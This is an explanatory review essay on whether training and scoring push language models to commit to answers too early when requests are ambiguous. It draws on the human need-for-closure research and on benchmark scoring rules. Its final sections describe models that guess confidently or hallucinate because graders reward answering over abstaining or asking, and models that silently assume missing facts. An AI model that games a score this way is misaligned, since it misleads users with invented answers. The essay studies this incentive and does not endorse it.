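# Does Training Push Language Models Toward Premature Closure Under Ambiguity?

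## What premature closure means for a language model

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers requests. Many requests leave something unclear, so the assistant must either choose an answer or wait for more information. Premature closure means committing to an answer or action when asking, checking or waiting would have been worth the time and effort. Psychologists use the term "need for closure" for a person's desire for a definite answer, whatever that answer is. The way developers train and score models might produce something similar.

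*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of a dog whose vet has prescribed the steroid prednisone at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give her but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A model can respond in four ways. It can assume a weight, say 10 kilograms, and answer 50 milligrams. It can cover every case with a short table or the rule "five milligrams for each kilogram she weighs". It can ask for the dog's weight. Or it can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by pointing out that the dose depends on a weight the owner hasn't given.

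A model that makes an assumption may state it or leave it unstated, which affects whether the user can catch a mistake. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents (models that look for material and write long answers on their own), sorts responses by whether the agent asks, states its assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed a gap. A dog owner who reads "50 mg if she weighs 10 kg" can correct a wrong weight, but may not notice the mistake if the answer is only "give her 50 mg". Kirichenko and colleagues count clarifying questions and caveats as "abstention", along with refusals, so a high abstention rate in their results does not show that a model asks.

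### Several readings, missing facts and ignorance

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" as an example of a request with several readings. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Other requests have a clear meaning but lack a fact needed to answer them. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) places these two difficulties at different steps. A model first turns a request into a problem, with some quantities, rules that connect them and a target to find, and then solves it. A request with several readings could become several problems, each with its own answer, while a request with a missing fact becomes a single problem that can't be solved. In the paper's example, Janet had x eggs and ate one, so she has y = x − 1 left, and y can't be found without x.

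A request counts as ambiguous only when it has several readings or leaves out needed facts, because in both cases the user can supply the missing information. A gap in the model's own knowledge is different. Suppose the user names the 2016 film and the model has no record of its cast. The request is complete and has one reading, and the user can't help because she doesn't know the answer either, so the model should look it up or abstain. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) makes the same practical distinction, saying that a question is useful when the user's intent is unclear and the model has the knowledge to answer once the user clarifies.

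Researchers define "underspecified" differently. Li and colleagues use it only for requests that lack a fact, as does *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses it for both kinds of ambiguity.

Real questions are often ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 items from AmbigQA, a collection of real questions with possible readings written out by annotators. The annotators had marked 575 of the items as ambiguous, with an average of more than four readings each. Some questions leave out the year ("Who was the president?"), some leave out the country, and some don't specify how specific the answer should be ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?"). Missing facts are harder to spot than competing readings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point out that competing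 readings are present in the request, but nothing in the request signals a missing fact, and a model can assume a value for it and answer confidently.

Evidence about ignorance still bears on all this, partly because ignorance and ambiguity are hard to tell apart from outside. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, write the probability of an answer a to a question q as

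P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) · P(d | q),

where the sum runs over the possible readings d. Uncertainty about the question sits in P(d | q), and uncertainty about the world sits in P(a | d). Take a model that has both casts and gives each film an even chance. It will produce Holloway half the time and Johansson half the time. Another model is sure that the user means the 2016 film but wavers between two actresses, and it also splits its answers evenly. Anyone who measures only the spread of the answers gets the same number for both. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports the same difficulty in practice: common uncertainty measures, even in combination, do not separate the two.

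A model can also appear to close prematurely because it does not know the other answers. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, meaning all the correct answers to a question, from model ambiguity, meaning those that a particular model can reach. A model whose training data covered only the 2016 film will answer Johansson at once because it has no alternative to weigh. On AmbigQA, larger models reached more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of reaching them all.

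Training that favours guessing over saying "I don't know" may also favour guessing over asking a clarifying question such as "which film?" This is an inference from the similarity between the two choices, and it may not hold, since a model could learn to admit ignorance without learning to ask for clarification.

### When an early answer is premature

In medicine, premature closure is an established name for a diagnostic error. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, found that physicians, residents and students frequently made this error when they drew up problem lists from case abstracts. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, audited patients' records and judged the diagnostic conclusion unjustified in 24 of 35. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined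 100 diagnostic errors and found that the most common single cause was a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, have since applied the term "premature closure" to language models.

A doctor has to stop considering alternatives at some point, and so does a model. What makes a stop premature is that going on would have paid. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule. The model holds probabilities over what the user might want or what the facts might be. Let V(now) be the expected worth of the best action on those probabilities. For a possible question q, the model simulates each reply, finds the best action after it, and averages the results by how likely each reply is; call that V(after q). If c is the time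 and trouble that the question costs the user, the net value of asking is

V(after q) − V(now) − c.

The model should ask the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise it should commit. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog is equally likely to weigh 10 or 30 kilograms, and that the right dose is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Naming a dose now has an expected value of 0. Asking first raises it to 10, and if asking subtracts 1, the net value of asking is 9. Guessing silently is therefore premature closure. Giving the rule "five milligrams for each kilogram" is not, since the owner can work out the dose herself. For the snake request, suppose nine in ten people who ask mean the 2016 film, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and asking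 subtracts 0.2. Answering at once has an expected value of 0.9, and asking first raises it to at most 1. That gain of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.2 lost by asking, so the model should answer even though the request is ambiguous.

A fixed confidence threshold would not account for the stakes, because the same level of confidence can justify answering a question about a cartoon but asking for clarification about a drug. Dong and colleagues tested this with two versions of a guessing game, in which a correct answer was worth 1 for naming an animal and 10 for naming a disease. With a penalty of 0.01 for each question the model asked, their rule reached a total utility of 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18.

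However, their method relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that considers only one *Jungle Book* will compute that asking has no value. That may explain its answer, but judging whether it closed prematurely requires a standard outside the model. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gets one by posing decisions as optimisation problems, for which a solver computes exactly how much each missing fact can change the best decision. *LHAW* removes details from a task and runs agents on what remains. It classes a detail as critical if the agents consistently fail without it, and as benign if its absence does no harm. The solver is more exact but needs a problem with a formal solution. Agent trials work on messier tasks, but which details count as critical depends on which agents took part.

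A model can also answer correctly despite closing prematurely. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model medical multiple-choice questions with most of the patient's details withheld and told it to pick an option without asking questions. It was right in 58 to 69 per cent of cases, compared with 86 to 91 per cent when it had the full details. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give full credit for the lucky early answers.

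### How training makes an assistant

Most current assistants go through four stages of training. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

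Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of prediction to a much smaller set of example conversations, which teach the model to respond like an assistant. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that open training sets contain few requests with missing facts. Such sets would give a model few examples of a good assistant holding back from answering.

In preference training, human raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores new replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of raters. The model attempts a maths problem or writes code, the program checks the result, and correct results are rewarded.

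Only preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers involve reward in the strict sense. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation. If a model already commits too early after supervised fine-tuning, reward did not start the habit, although it may strengthen it later. However, the example conversations used for fine-tuning may come from an older model already trained with reward.

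### Three claims in one question

The idea that training pushes language models toward premature closure combines at least three claims: that models commit too early, that reward causes this, and that the behaviour is one general tendency resembling a motive. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

To show that models commit too early, a researcher needs tasks where the value of asking is known. The researcher also needs clear requests for comparison, because a model that questioned everything would never close prematurely but would be useless. Huang and colleagues come close to the right measurement. They record whether the facts a model has gathered determine the answer, separately from whether its answer is correct, and they run each problem with every possible hidden answer so that guessing the likeliest one doesn't help. In logic problems that lacked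 two facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Across the wider set of tasks, models often stopped asking before they had enough information.

None of that shows where the behaviour comes from. Testing the claim about reward requires comparing the same model before and after a stage of training, or two copies trained under different rewards. Su and Cardie tested ten finished models and found that they often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. They attributed this to training that rewards answers people find helpful, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't vary the reward. Kirichenko and colleagues' design is better suited to this question because they compare successive versions of Tülu 3, whose developers published the model after each stage of training. But a new stage brings new data as well as a new reward, and either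 could cause a change in behaviour.

The claim that models have a general tendency toward premature closure requires the most evidence. In people, the theory attributes both seizing (taking the first information that yields an answer) and freezing (keeping that answer against later evidence) to one underlying desire. A comparable tendency in models need not involve feelings, but it would make their behavior consistent. After controlling for ability, the models that answer ambiguous medical requests too soon should also do so in travel booking, and should be the ones that hold on to their answers afterwards. Kirichenko and colleagues found no model that ranked best across all 20 of their datasets. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on some questions with false premises but not in general. These results are only weak evidence against a single ordering of models, because the datasets mix ambiguity with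 ignorance and outdated knowledge.

Early commitment can also arise without a motive. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which began with a striking but misleading detail. The detail cut average diagnostic accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11, and the students spent about a tenth less time on each word. The researchers conclude that premature closure is a consequence of confidence in an early wrong idea, not a bias in its own right, though they had also told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often correct. A model might likewise commit early simply because its first guess has a high probability, so the most informative cases are those in which the model commits even though its first guess is weak.

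## Seizing and freezing in people

Need-for-closure theory explains early commitment by how much a person wants an answer, which is separate from how sure they are of their first idea. Experiments on the theory usually give all participants the same information and vary only how attractive it is to finish. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski began this work in the early 1980s, and *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) reviews the theory and its evidence. It describes the need for closure as both a stable trait that differs between people and a state that circumstances can bring on in anyone.

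### Any answer or a particular one

*The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (Kruglanski, 2004) distinguishes nonspecific from specific needs for closure, using the example of an applicant's score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. An admissions officer wants to know the score so that she can decide on the application, and any score will let her do that, so her need is nonspecific. The applicant's mother also wants to know the score, but she wants it to be high, so her need is specific. "Need for closure" without qualification means the nonspecific kind.

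Both kinds of need can make people stop looking early. In a 1992 study that Kruglanski reviews, Ditto and Lopez invented an enzyme deficiency, then told some participants that they had it and others that they did not. Those told they did not have it were quicker to decide that their test was complete, because they liked the answer. A nonspecific need for closure would have made both groups stop equally early, so attributing an early stop to that need requires checking that the person would have stopped just as early at the opposite answer.

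The handbook chapter *Motivated Thinking* puts the wish for accuracy and the wish for a clear decision in the same class, as motives that don't favour any particular conclusion. In practice the two tend to conflict, since people usually need more information to be accurate but seek less when they want closure. Kruglanski doubts that people notice this trade-off. In his view, a person who gives up accuracy in a hurry and a person who puts off an answer for fear of a mistake both believe they have considered about the right amount of information.

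### When seizing turns into freezing

According to the theory, people with a high need for closure find it unpleasant to lack an answer. They want to get one soon, which Kruglanski and Webster call the urgency tendency, and to keep it, which they call the permanence tendency. Urgency leads to seizing, in which people welcome suggestions, and permanence leads to freezing, in which they resist them. Seizing happens before a belief crystallises from a tentative guess into a firm opinion, and freezing happens after. A high need for closure should therefore make people easier to persuade before that point and harder to persuade afterwards.

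Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested this in 1993 with a mock jury case. Each participant read about a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company, wrote down a verdict, and then discussed the case with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued the opposite side. Half of the participants had also received a legal analysis that favoured one party, so they began the discussion with a fairly firm opinion, while the rest had only a hunch. Some people in each group did all this next to a noisy computer printer, on the theory that noise makes thinking harder and so makes people more eager to finish.

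As Kruglanski reports, noise had opposite effects in the two groups. Among people with only a hunch, those who sat by the printer tended to move further toward the partner's verdict and argued for less time. Among people who had read the legal analysis, those by the printer were harder to persuade. If noise had only made people irritable, it would probably have pushed both groups the same way. But noise might also make people fall back on whatever opinion is available, their own if they have one and the partner's if they don't, which would explain the results without a desire for closure. The second study in the series is more useful on this point because it dropped the noise and instead compared people who scored high and low on a questionnaire about the need for closure. It found the same reversal.

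Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx (2002), whose study Kruglanski also describes, found a similar break among shoppers. They had people choose repeatedly among brands of detergent and margarine in a simulated store, and took crystallisation to be the point at which a shopper began to apply one rule, such as going by price, and kept to it until the end. People with a high need for closure were more likely to reach that point. They also looked at more product information before it than after it, a difference that people with a low need for closure did not show.

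The theory predicts the reverse for people who want to avoid closure. They should be content to ignore new information while a question is open, and become interested in it once the evidence starts to settle the question.

### What raises and lowers the need

Kruglanski assumes that the need for closure rises with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of lacking one. A deadline raises it because an answer allows a person to act in time. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and a dull task raise it because an answer ends tiresome thinking. It also rises when other people admire decisiveness or when the situation requires a judgement. Fear of being wrong usually lowers it, although a person who wants to be right may accept an answer sooner if it comes from a source she trusts completely. Having to justify the judgement to someone usually lowers it too. Enjoying the task also lowers it, as does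 an answer that would cause trouble, such as a verdict on which of two quarrelling friends is right.

*The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) compared the effects of time pressure and the fear of being wrong in three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. One experiment concerned the primacy effect, the tendency to judge a person mainly by whatever one learns first. A description that begins with good qualities and moves on to bad ones leaves a better overall impression than the same description in reverse, although the order carries no information. Time pressure strengthened this effect, and telling participants that they would have to account for their judgements weakened it.

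Another of the experiments used numerical anchoring, where a person starts from some number and adjusts it too little. Participants judged which of two events was more likely, and some of the events were compounds. If a single draw from a drawer gives a red sock with probability q, and each draw leaves the odds unchanged, the chance of red on all of n draws is

qⁿ,

and the chance of red at least once is

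1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each draw has a 0.9 chance of being red, the chance that seven draws are all red is only 0.48. If each has a 0.1 chance, the chance of at least one red in seven is 0.52. People tend to start from the single-draw probability and adjust too little, so they overestimate the first probability and underestimate the second. Kruglanski and Freund found that time pressure generally made both errors larger and accountability made them smaller. They predicted the same effects for ethnic stereotypes, which give people a judgement before they have any evidence about the individual.

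Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen replicated the first-impression result in 1985 using other ways of changing the need for closure. In two of the three experiments in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, they raised the need by asking for a global impression of the person rather than setting a deadline. In two, they lowered it by stressing the harm a mistake would do to the person being judged. The predictions held in all three. Fatigue also strengthens primacy effects. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) found stronger effects in students who had just sat a long final examination than in students who were not tired. The variety of methods strengthens the evidence because a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. However, these replications come from the group that proposed the theory, so they are weaker evidence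 than the same number of results from independent laboratories would be.

Other experiments measured how much information people gather before they settle on an answer. Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987) showed participants digits so briefly that they were barely visible, and let them ask for as many repeat showings as they liked. They told some participants that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, which was meant to raise the need for closure, and promised others extra credit for getting nine of ten digits right. The first group asked for the fewest showings and the second for the most, with an uninstructed group in between. In a companion study, participants tried to identify combs, toothbrushes and similar objects from close-up photographs taken at odd angles, and those with a raised need for closure listed fewer possibilities before choosing one. Kruglanski describes a similar result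 for hiring, in which people with a high need for closure asked for fewer pages of a job candidate's file before forming an impression, and people who had to account for their judgement asked for more.

The need for closure also affects which questions people ask. Kruglanski and Mayseless (1988) had participants work out whether someone belonged to a certain profession. Under a high need for closure, participants preferred to ask about typical features of, for example, an architect, while under a need to avoid closure they preferred questions that would separate architects from, say, painters. An interest in visual aesthetics fits both professions, so a "yes" to a question about it seems to confirm that the person is an architect but doesn't rule out that they are a painter.

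People with a high need for closure are often more confident even though they have looked at less information. Kruglanski attributes this to their having thought of fewer alternatives that could compete with their answer. Al Essa and colleagues argued instead that the confidence comes first. Both could be true of the same person, since confidence may end a search and ending the search may then add to the confidence. High confidence at the moment of commitment therefore can't show whether the confidence or the end of the search came first.

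### Whichever idea comes first

A need for any answer should not favour a particular one, and an experiment by Webster (1993) tests this better than most. It uses a common error in judging people. When someone reads out a speech that another person told them to give, listeners still tend to think that the speaker believes it. The usual explanation is that listeners first assume the speaker means it, and that allowing for the circumstances takes a further step.

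Webster varied participants' need for closure by changing what they expected to do next. Some expected to watch a comedy video, which made judging a speech about student exchange programmes seem tedious. Others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics, which made judging the speech seem rather attractive. Kruglanski reports that those expecting the comedy made the error most and those expecting the lecture made it least.

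In a later study, Webster changed which explanation came to mind first. She introduced the experiment as research on how participants give in to subtle pressure from experimenters, so that they would first think the situation had made the writer produce the essay. This time, people with the more tedious task attributed the essay more to the situation, but only when it agreed with the writer's known opinion. When it disagreed, situational pressure was the obvious explanation for everyone, and the need for closure made no difference. The same motive thus strengthened opposite conclusions depending on which idea came first, which is hard to explain as a preference for one conclusion.

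### The Need for Closure Scale

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a questionnaire that measures the need as a trait. It has five facets: preference for order, preference for predictability, discomfort with ambiguity, closed-mindedness and decisiveness. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" (discomfort with ambiguity) and "I usually see the one best solution very quickly" (decisiveness). People with high scores show stronger primacy effects, as people under time pressure do, and Webster found that they are also more prone to the error about speeches.

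In 1997 Neuberg, Judice and West objected that the scale does not measure one thing. Scores on four of its five facets tend to rise together, but scores on the fifth, decisiveness, do not rise with them. Roets's doctoral thesis, *The need for closure concept disclosed* (2007), found a correlation of −0.32 between decisiveness and discomfort with ambiguity among 164 criminology students, and no reliable correlation between decisiveness and the other three facets. People who dislike uncertainty are, if anything, slightly less decisive. An indecisive person who hates uncertainty would therefore get a total score similar to that of a decisive person who doesn't mind it.

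Neuberg and colleagues also suggested that the decisiveness items might measure seizing and the items for the other facets might measure freezing. Kruglanski and colleagues replied the same year that this was purely speculative. Later tests in American, European and South Korean samples didn't settle whether one factor or two fits the scale better, but decisiveness was distinct from the other facets in all of them.

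Roets and his colleagues then tested the suggestion by measuring behaviour. Their measures of seizing were how fast students guessed at sock-drawer probabilities, how long they spent on digits that nobody could see properly, and how few options they viewed before answering analogy problems that had no correct answer. To measure freezing, they had students rate how much they liked a person after learning one trait, and again after learning a second. Small revisions and quick second ratings counted as freezing. The two groups of facets did not match seizing and freezing in the way Neuberg and colleagues had proposed.

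One result in the same data is a problem for Kruglanski's side too. The seizing tasks and the freezing measures formed two separate clusters, which correlated at −0.03. If one desire drives both, people who seize should also tend to freeze, and in this sample they didn't. The result is tentative because all three freezing measures came from one task, and Roets had adjusted one of them to remove general speed of response, which may also have removed some of the shared tendency. It still matters because the link between seizing and freezing is the boldest part of the theory.

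The problem with the decisiveness items was simpler. Mannetti and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that they measure whether a person can decide quickly, when they should measure whether the person needs to. Roets and Van Hiel wrote replacement items about the need. They report that the new items capture the motive better and bring the scale closer to measuring one thing. Total scores from the original scale mix a motive with an ability, so findings based on them warrant some caution.

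### Motive or mental capacity

Many of the classic experiments have a related weakness. Time pressure, noise and fatigue may make people want to finish, but they also make it harder to think. A tired student who judges a stranger by the first two adjectives might do so because they can't keep the rest in mind, not because they want closure.

Some of the evidence above avoids this problem. A comedy video in the next room doesn't make participants less capable, and neither does asking them for a global impression. Telling them that intelligent people have clear-cut opinions doesn't either, but it gives them a reason to look decisive, which isn't quite the same as wanting an answer.

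Roets and colleagues tried to measure the two influences separately in *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008). They used Wright and Kirby's model of effort, in which the difficulty of a task relative to a person's capacity determines how much effort it requires, and motivation sets the most effort the person is willing to give. A motivated person should therefore work harder as a task gets harder, and give up only when it becomes impossible. A person with little motivation should reach their limit early and stay there.

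Eighty-four students identified masked digits on a screen and could press a key for another look whenever they wanted. The digits appeared for 50 milliseconds in the easiest block and 20 in the last, which earlier participants had judged impossible. Students without special instructions asked for more looks as the task got harder and for fewer once it became impossible, and students who expected a ranking of their skill did much the same. Students under time pressure or hearing a constant beep took about the same number of looks throughout. The procedure partly produced this result in the time-pressure group, because those students saw a prompt to respond faster whenever they took more than five seconds. The noise group had no such prompt, so its result is more convincing.

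Accuracy fell as well. Roets gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Condition | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 93 | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| Time pressure | 84 | 67 | 41 | 17 |
| Noise | 80 | 65 | 48 | 25 |
| Fear of being wrong | 91 | 72 | 51 | 21 |

To test whether the motive alone could produce this, Roets divided 37 students who had worked without time pressure or noise by their scores on the revised scale. Low scorers went from 2.4 looks per digit on the easy block to 4.5 on the hard one. High scorers went only from 2.4 to 3.3, an increase too small to be statistically reliable, but they were no less accurate. Roets concludes that time pressure and noise weaken the motivation to gather information and also reduce capacity, and that the reduced capacity is what lowers accuracy.

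This is a sensible reading, though a sample of 37 split in half could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy. Extra looks may also not help on this task, since the number of looks had no reliable relation to accuracy in an earlier experiment with 75 students. If they don't help, high scorers lost no accuracy by taking fewer, and their early stop was not premature. The experiment shows that the motive reduces searching, but testing whether it also leads to worse answers would require a task in which searching helps.

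The human evidence supports the view that the need for closure is a real motive, mainly because it can change behaviour when nothing has reduced people's capacity to think. Results that rely only on deadlines, noise or fatigue are weaker evidence because they can't separate the motive's effect from that of reduced capacity.

### When wanting certainty means more work

People with a high need for closure sometimes work harder than others, according to studies reviewed in *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024). Viola and colleagues (2015) showed participants clouds of moving dots and asked which way most were going. People with a high need for closure took longer to decide, especially when a correct answer earned money.

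In a series of experiments by Sankaran and colleagues (2017), the effect of the need for closure on effort depended on whether participants could stop early. Participants had 25 reasoning problems, and after the sixth they could press a button to declare that they had reached their goal and end the session. With the button available, people with a higher need for closure put in less effort and scored fewer points, unless they cared about the score. When the researchers removed the button, so that participants could finish only by solving the problems, people with a higher need put in more effort and scored better.

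Kossowska and colleagues conclude that people with a high need for closure want certainty and will use whatever means they expect to deliver it. They name three circumstances that favour more thinking: having good reason to believe that careful thought works best, having no ready-made answer, and having lost faith in one's usual shortcuts. This fits the idea of crystallisation, that a person without an opinion is eager for information.

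It also creates a difficulty, because the theory can now fit both a person who grabs the first hint and a person who searches at length before forming an opinion. It therefore explains little unless it predicts beforehand which will happen. The digit task has produced both results. In Roets's thesis, people with a high need asked for fewer looks at the hard digits. Kossowska and colleagues describe another study by Roets and Van Hiel, also from 2008, in which people with a high need asked for more looks at barely visible digits, and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose as they did. The arousal suggests that such people find an open question uncomfortable, but it doesn't show whether they will guess or look again.

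Threat has similarly mixed effects. Czernatowicz-Kukuczka and colleagues had measured anxiety and religious belief in a group of people in the weeks before the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, and they questioned the same people again within a week after the attacks. Anxiety had risen, and so had religious orthodoxy, a strict attachment to doctrine that other studies link to a high need for closure. A more open form of religious belief had not changed. This fits the idea that threat makes people want firm answers, but the study had no unthreatened comparison group, and the link from orthodoxy to the need for closure is inferred. Threats to a person's confidence can have the opposite effect. After a failure, a loss of control or a reminder of their own bad conduct, people with a high need for closure may stop trusting what they already believe, and Kossowska and colleagues report that they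 then rely less on stereotypes and think more carefully.

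## How scoring rules make answering beat asking

According to Kruglanski, people want closure more when having an answer benefits them. For a language model, that benefit could come from a score. A model that earns points only for correct answers gains nothing by pointing out that a question is unclear. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to hallucinations, or confident false statements, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that these errors begin in pretraining and persist because models are scored in a way that gives no credit for admitting that they don't know.

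Their argument is about ignorance. Extending it to ambiguity requires three premises:

1. Common scoring methods give no credit for abstaining or asking.
2. Developers train models, and choose between them, in ways that raise such scores.
3. The resulting habit of answering carries over to ambiguous requests from users.

### When a guess is worth it

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

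p − (1 − p)L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to three points raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90 per cent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none.

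Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of the zero-penalty case. If a grader awards only 1 or 0, and always 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. This is because some possible answer must have a chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. The proof assumes that a right answer exists. If a question has none, guessing and abstaining both score 0.

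Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces this threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. A grader can produce the same threshold without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

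### Answering or asking

An invented example extends this to ambiguity. A request has two readings, and the user has a 60 per cent chance of meaning one and a 40 per cent chance of meaning the other. Once the model knows which she means, it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If the model answers the likelier reading without asking, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it asks first, its expected score is 0.90 minus any penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better whenever the penalty is less than 0.36.

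In the rule that Dong and colleagues use, V(now) is 0.54 and V(after q) is 0.90. Scoring that stops after one turn leaves out V(after q) because the user never gets to reply. The question therefore scores 0, and answering wins by 0.54 even if asking would have barely inconvenienced the user.

Penalising errors only partly corrects this. With a penalty of 1, answering at once is worth 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, which is still more than the 0 for not answering. With a penalty of 3 it is worth −0.84, so the model should hold back. But a one-turn score gives 0 to both "which one do you mean?" and "I don't know", although the question would be worth 0.60, minus whatever is deducted for asking, if the user could answer it.

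More generally, let r be the probability of the likelier reading and a the model's accuracy once it knows the reading. Asking pays when its cost is below

a(1 − r)(1 + L).

The formula assumes that an answer to the wrong reading is always wrong. It also leaves out answering both readings, which may be the best reply when there are only two and the answers are short. This is less practical when a question has many readings, or when the model has to act, for example by booking one of two flights.

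### What benchmarks give credit for

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An invented answer could therefore outscore "I don't know", and a grader could easily give a clarifying question a 3 or 4 too.

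Ravikumar reaches the same conclusion about four older benchmarks. On the two with four answer options, guessing at random earns an average of 0.25 per question, while abstaining earns 0.

Some tests do give credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias with questions such as which of two people seen running from a bombing planted the bomb. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct option is that the answer can't be determined. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a public index of factual reliability that subtracts points for errors and gives 0 for abstaining. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth out of the 36 models tested, and all but one of those models attempted at least 65 per cent of the questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests have little influence while most headline results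 still reward accuracy alone. Their review supports this for the leaderboards of 2025, but it covers only ten benchmarks, and leaderboards change quickly.

For ambiguity, the choice of questions matters more than the lack of credit. Most of these benchmarks use questions that are meant to have one right answer, and a model that asks for clarification of a clear question deserves no credit. SWE-bench is more relevant because its tasks come from real GitHub reports, which may omit details a programmer would ask about. A model that replied with a question would get the same mark as one that wrote a faulty fix. BBQ rewards a model for recognising that a fact is missing, but the model does this by choosing a listed option, so it never has to decide to ask.

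### From a score to a habit

A benchmark score can't change a model unless developers act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Ravikumar distinguishes three points where incentives can have an effect: the reward during training, the choice of which model to release, and decisions about the product. A benchmark affects training directly only if developers also use it as training data.

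In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the reward is itself a score, so the second premise is true almost by definition. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the usual reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the same practice for short factual questions, where expressing uncertainty scores 0, the same as an error.

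The threshold also roughly predicts what such a reward does to a small model. Solving the formula for the penalty gives a break-even value of p/(1 − p), above which a model with accuracy p should stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, started with a model that solved 70 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems, so its break-even penalty was about 2.3. The model still answered after training with a penalty of about 3, but had almost stopped after training with one of about 9. It probably kept answering slightly above the break-even penalty because its accuracy improved during training.

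Scoring rules can also affect which finished model a developer prefers, though this link is looser. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and only 20.8 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini. But when the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8 per cent against 20.2, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

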